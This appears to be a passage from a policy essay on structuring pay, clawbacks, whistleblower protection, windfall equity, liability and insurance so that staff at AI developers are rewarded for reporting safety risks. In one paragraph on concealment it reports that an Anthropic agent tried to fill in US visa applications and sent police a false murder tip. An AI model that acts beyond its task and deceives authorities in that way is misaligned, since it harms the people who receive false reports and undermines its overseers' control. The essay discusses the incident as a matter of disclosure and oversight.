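Under this package, the engineer loses $150,000 instead of $300,000 if she raises the alarm, which is less than the $200,000 she loses on average by staying silent, so she is better off speaking up. If she joined the team that evaluates risk, the company would replace her shares with cash.

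The chief executive in this example is a hired manager, since a founder with $20 billion of stock would barely notice these sums. If she delays a model and the share price falls by 10%, she loses $7 million, compared with $10 million if the whole award were in shares. She loses the $7 million only if the price is still down when her shares vest. The held-back $30 million doesn't grow with the share price, so a risky launch can't increase it. Making either holding period longer would help catch faults that surface slowly, but staff would wait longer for their pay. To choose both periods well, a developer would need its own data on how quickly faults surface.

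### What should trigger a penalty

A natural ground for cancelling pay is a breach of the company's safety framework, the document that sets out what it will do as its models become more dangerous. But a company can rewrite its framework. Anthropic's once required it to pause training if a model's abilities exceeded the company's ability to control them. In February 2026 it replaced that rule with what it called "public goals" (Duffy and Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic ditches its core safety promise*). Missing a goal is not as clear a breach as breaking a rule, so a panel would struggle to decide whether it justified cancelling $30 million. Tying pay to the framework would also give executives a personal reason to keep it vague.

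The contract could instead list a few duties, such as running certain tests, giving the board the full results and waiting for a review before release. An independent committee could update the tests as models change, so executives couldn't weaken them to protect their pay.

For most staff, concealment is a better ground. It doesn't depend on the framework, and nobody has to suffer harm before the company can act. The hard part is establishing what someone knew and when. In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that one of its agents had tried to fill in US visa applications and had sent police a false tip about a murder. According to *Strict liability is gaining traction* (Kahn, 2026), Anthropic told the governments involved months after the events but seems to have learned of them only by searching old logs. A rule that treated every late report as concealment would discourage such searches.

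An outside auditor could find problems that staff missed or hid. The voluntary accord that six companies signed at the White House in September 2026 calls for an external auditor and an independent board committee on safety, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Anthropic's draft federal bill would require registered outside evaluators to report certain imminent risks to the government within 72 hours, as Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains. A company could freeze unpaid awards whenever it received such a report. It should not cancel them automatically, because staff would tell an auditor less if the findings could directly cost them money.

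### Who decides, and who is protected

The panel needs members who neither work for the company nor own its shares. This may rule out the board's safety committee, because directors often receive much of their pay in stock, as Anthropic's do. The panel could consist of a retired judge, a security engineer and an employment lawyer, each serving a single term for a fixed cash fee. An employee who lost her award could appeal to a separate arbitrator. The company would hold the money until the appeal ended, and pay it with interest if she won.

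Demanding strong proof protects innocent people but weakens the penalty. If the panel cleared half of those who had hidden something, the engineer's 40% risk would fall to 20%. The package would then need to hold back more than $750,000 for someone with $1.5 million of shares.

Protecting honest reports matters just as much. Suppose an engineer with $3 million of shares believes she has a 5% chance of losing her held-back pay even if she speaks up, perhaps because an angry manager accuses her of reporting too late. Speaking up reduces her risk of forfeiture by only 35 percentage points, so the held-back pay must exceed about $857,000, instead of $750,000, to give her a financial reason to report. If she thinks she is as likely to lose the money by speaking as by staying silent, no penalty is large enough to give her that reason.

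The contract should therefore protect any report she honestly believes, even if it proves wrong, and name the people she may tell. The Los Angeles Times' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls* (2026) reports that the researchers OpenAI dismissed in autumn 2026 complained that "fear and unclear rules" were holding back safety work. If the company dismissed the engineer within a year of a report, she could keep her award unless the panel found separate serious misconduct.

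Shared penalties can undo this protection because anyone who reported a colleague would lose money, and so would the rest of her team. The team bonus for few reported incidents, described earlier, has the same problem. Individual penalties are safer for engineers. A shared penalty makes more sense for the few executives who approve a release together, provided it exempts anyone who recorded an objection beforehand.

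### Windfall equity

The proposed windfall equity award would pay out only if AI turned out to be safe and hugely beneficial, so it would tie pay to outcomes for the public as well as for the company.

Suppose the engineer trades her $3 million of shares for a promise of $6 million if that event happens, which she thinks is 50% likely. She considers Release B from the earlier example, which has a 2% chance of causing a disaster. The release would lower her chance of being paid from 50% to 49% and cost her $60,000 on average. If she had kept the shares, she would expect to gain $234,000 from the release.

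The condition for payment is hard to write. A contract might promise payment in 2045 if no AI accident has killed more than 1,000 people and the typical person's income has doubled. But incomes could double for reasons unrelated to AI, and a dangerous system could cause its first disaster in 2046. AI could also make people richer while taking away their control over important decisions, which neither measure would detect. A panel could judge the outcome more broadly, but employees would have to trust people who had not yet been chosen.

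*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) proposes a promise with a much clearer condition. A company would commit to donating part of its profits if they reached an extraordinary level, such as 1% of the world's economic output, a threshold that now exceeds $1 trillion a year. Accountants can measure profits, but a company could pass the threshold while doing great harm.

Sharing a windfall may still make companies more careful, by making it less important to win. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, model a race in which safety work slows a company down. When the companies know each other's abilities, the leader chooses

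safety = lead ÷ enmity

up to a maximum of 1. Safety is the chance of avoiding a disaster, the lead is the gap in ability between the top two companies, and enmity is how bad a rival's victory seems compared with a disaster. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.8, the leader accepts a 75% chance of disaster. If every company pledges a share of its winnings to good causes, enmity is multiplied by

(1 − share pledged) ÷ (1 − share pledged × dislike of the causes)

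where dislike is measured on the same scale as enmity. If the companies pledge half and their dislike of the causes is 0.2, enmity falls from 0.8 to about 0.44, and the chance of disaster falls to 55%.

Windfall equity could have a similar effect if it paid staff no matter which company succeeded, but if it paid only the winning company's staff, it would give staff more reason to race. The forum post *A windfall clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics* describes a related danger, in which a clause moves profits from a company's many shareholders to its chief executive.

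Windfall equity could probably only supplement ordinary pay, because the payment might be decades away. An individual engineer also has very little influence over how AI turns out for the world, so even a large award might not affect her daily decisions much.

### Penalties have to come before the disaster

A clawback can't deter executives from risking a disaster that would leave no company or court to enforce it. Success could also make a clawback unenforceable. Bova, Müller and Harack point out that a company with an enormous windfall might gain the power to disrupt legal proceedings and break its promises.

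The chief executive's package shows how much timing matters. On average, Release B would add $5.46 million to the value of her $70 million of shares. If the company collapsed, she would also lose her held-back $30 million, but a 2% chance of that reduces her expected gain by only $600,000, to $4.86 million.

Now suppose the release would break the company's testing rules, and the panel could cancel the $30 million for that even if nothing went wrong. Releasing would lose her money on average if the chance of the panel finding the breach were above about 17%. An auditor who examined every release could plausibly catch breaches that often. The penalty works because it punishes skipping the review, which is much easier to detect than a 2% risk of catastrophe.

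### Liability and insurance

Most of the engineer's package is still in shares, and their value doesn't reflect harm to outsiders unless the company has to pay for it. Suppose a developer worth $100 billion can release a model that would add $2 billion to its value but has a 5% chance of doing $60 billion of damage to others. The expected damage is $3 billion.

| What the developer has to pay | Average change in the developer's value | Average change in $1.5m of shares |
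|---|---|---|
| Nothing | +$2bn | +$30,000 |
| Damages in half of cases | +$0.5bn | +$7,500 |
| All damages | −$1bn | −$15,000 |

Under strict liability, the developer would pay for harm it caused even if it was not careless. The attraction is that ordinary shares would then give the engineer a reason to oppose the release, without any special term in her contract. Kahn notes drawbacks, including that strict liability could restrict open-source AI and push developers into competing with their own customers.

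American law is far from making developers pay every time. The Trump administration prefers liability to new safety rules, but courts have few precedents on whether the developer or the customer is responsible for what an AI agent does (Eastland, 2026, *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*). Representative Lori Trahan has proposed making it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make developers and operators liable for hacking by AI agents (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*).

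Liability may also have little effect on an executive who expects to leave before anything goes wrong. Insurance can help by making her company pay for the risk now, as Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*. If an insurer charged 10% more than the expected damage, covering the model above would cost $3.3 billion. If better safeguards reduced the chance of disaster to 1%, the premium would fall to $660 million. An executive with a profit-based bonus would gain from those safeguards if they cost less than $2.64 billion, even if she planned to leave the next year.

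A premium that did not depend on the company's safety work would have the opposite effect, creating the same moral hazard that critics see in California's wildfire law. Insurers can counter this by inspecting the company, making it bear part of each loss, or refusing to pay if it breaks agreed safety rules.

Insurance on this scale doesn't exist yet. Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* reports that the reinsurer Munich Re offers policies for AI errors with limits of up to $50 million, less than 0.1% of the damage in the example. Specialist insurers put the biggest developers' potential liabilities in the tens or even hundreds of billions of dollars. Trout suggests requiring developers to insure against catastrophes, ideally through a mutual insurer they own together, which would give each a financial reason to care about the others' safety. Even a mutual could not cover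 $1,000 billion of harm, however. Trout also works for an AI insurance company, which might gain from such a requirement.

Insurance could also affect executives personally. Companies usually buy insurance that protects directors and executives when someone sues them over their decisions. David Sacks, a member of the White House's AI task force, suggested that an insurer might in some cases deny this cover because staff had reported a safety issue internally. That would give executives a reason to fix reported problems quickly, but also to discourage staff from reporting them. National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave* predicts that insurers will start excluding AI from these policies anyway.

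### Wage law, rival offers and antitrust

California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, generally forbids employers from taking back wages they have already paid. Clawing back an engineer's cash or vested shares could therefore break the law even if she had agreed to it. Cancelling pay she has not yet earned is legally safer. In 2009 the state's Supreme Court let Citigroup keep a former stockbroker's restricted stock because he had resigned before it vested.

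The contract should therefore say that the engineer earns the $500,000 only if six years pass without a finding of concealment. But it should let her resign in protest without losing the whole award. If it let her keep half after two years, a court might decide that she had already earned that half and the company could no longer cancel it. The contract could apply the same condition to people who leave, but developers would need legal advice on whether a court would accept it.

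Strict terms need not make hiring much more expensive. If an honest engineer sees a 5% chance of losing her $500,000 unfairly, the condition costs her $25,000 on average, less than 1% of her $3 million package. Someone who expected to hide problems would want far more money to accept it, so the condition might deter people the company would rather not hire. A bigger threat is that a competitor could offer to replace any award her old employer cancels, which would remove the penalty.

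Developers could prevent this by agreeing on common terms, but American antitrust law restricts agreements between employers about pay. In 2015 Apple, Google, Intel and Adobe paid $415 million to settle employees' claims that they had agreed not to recruit each other's staff. An agreement to cancel the pay of anyone who conceals danger has a better justification, but it could still make every participant's offers less valuable to staff. The companies that signed the White House accord have agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, but negotiating pay terms at those meetings would be a legal risk.

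Each company could adopt the terms on its own, or ISS could publish a policy favouring them, as it has done for long vesting. A law would be more reliable because it could bind every developer and stop competitors from replacing cancelled awards. Democrats and Republicans both support bills to make safety frameworks compulsory, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Congress could add pay terms to one of these bills, but different parties will control Congress and the White House in 2027, so it is unclear what will pass or when.
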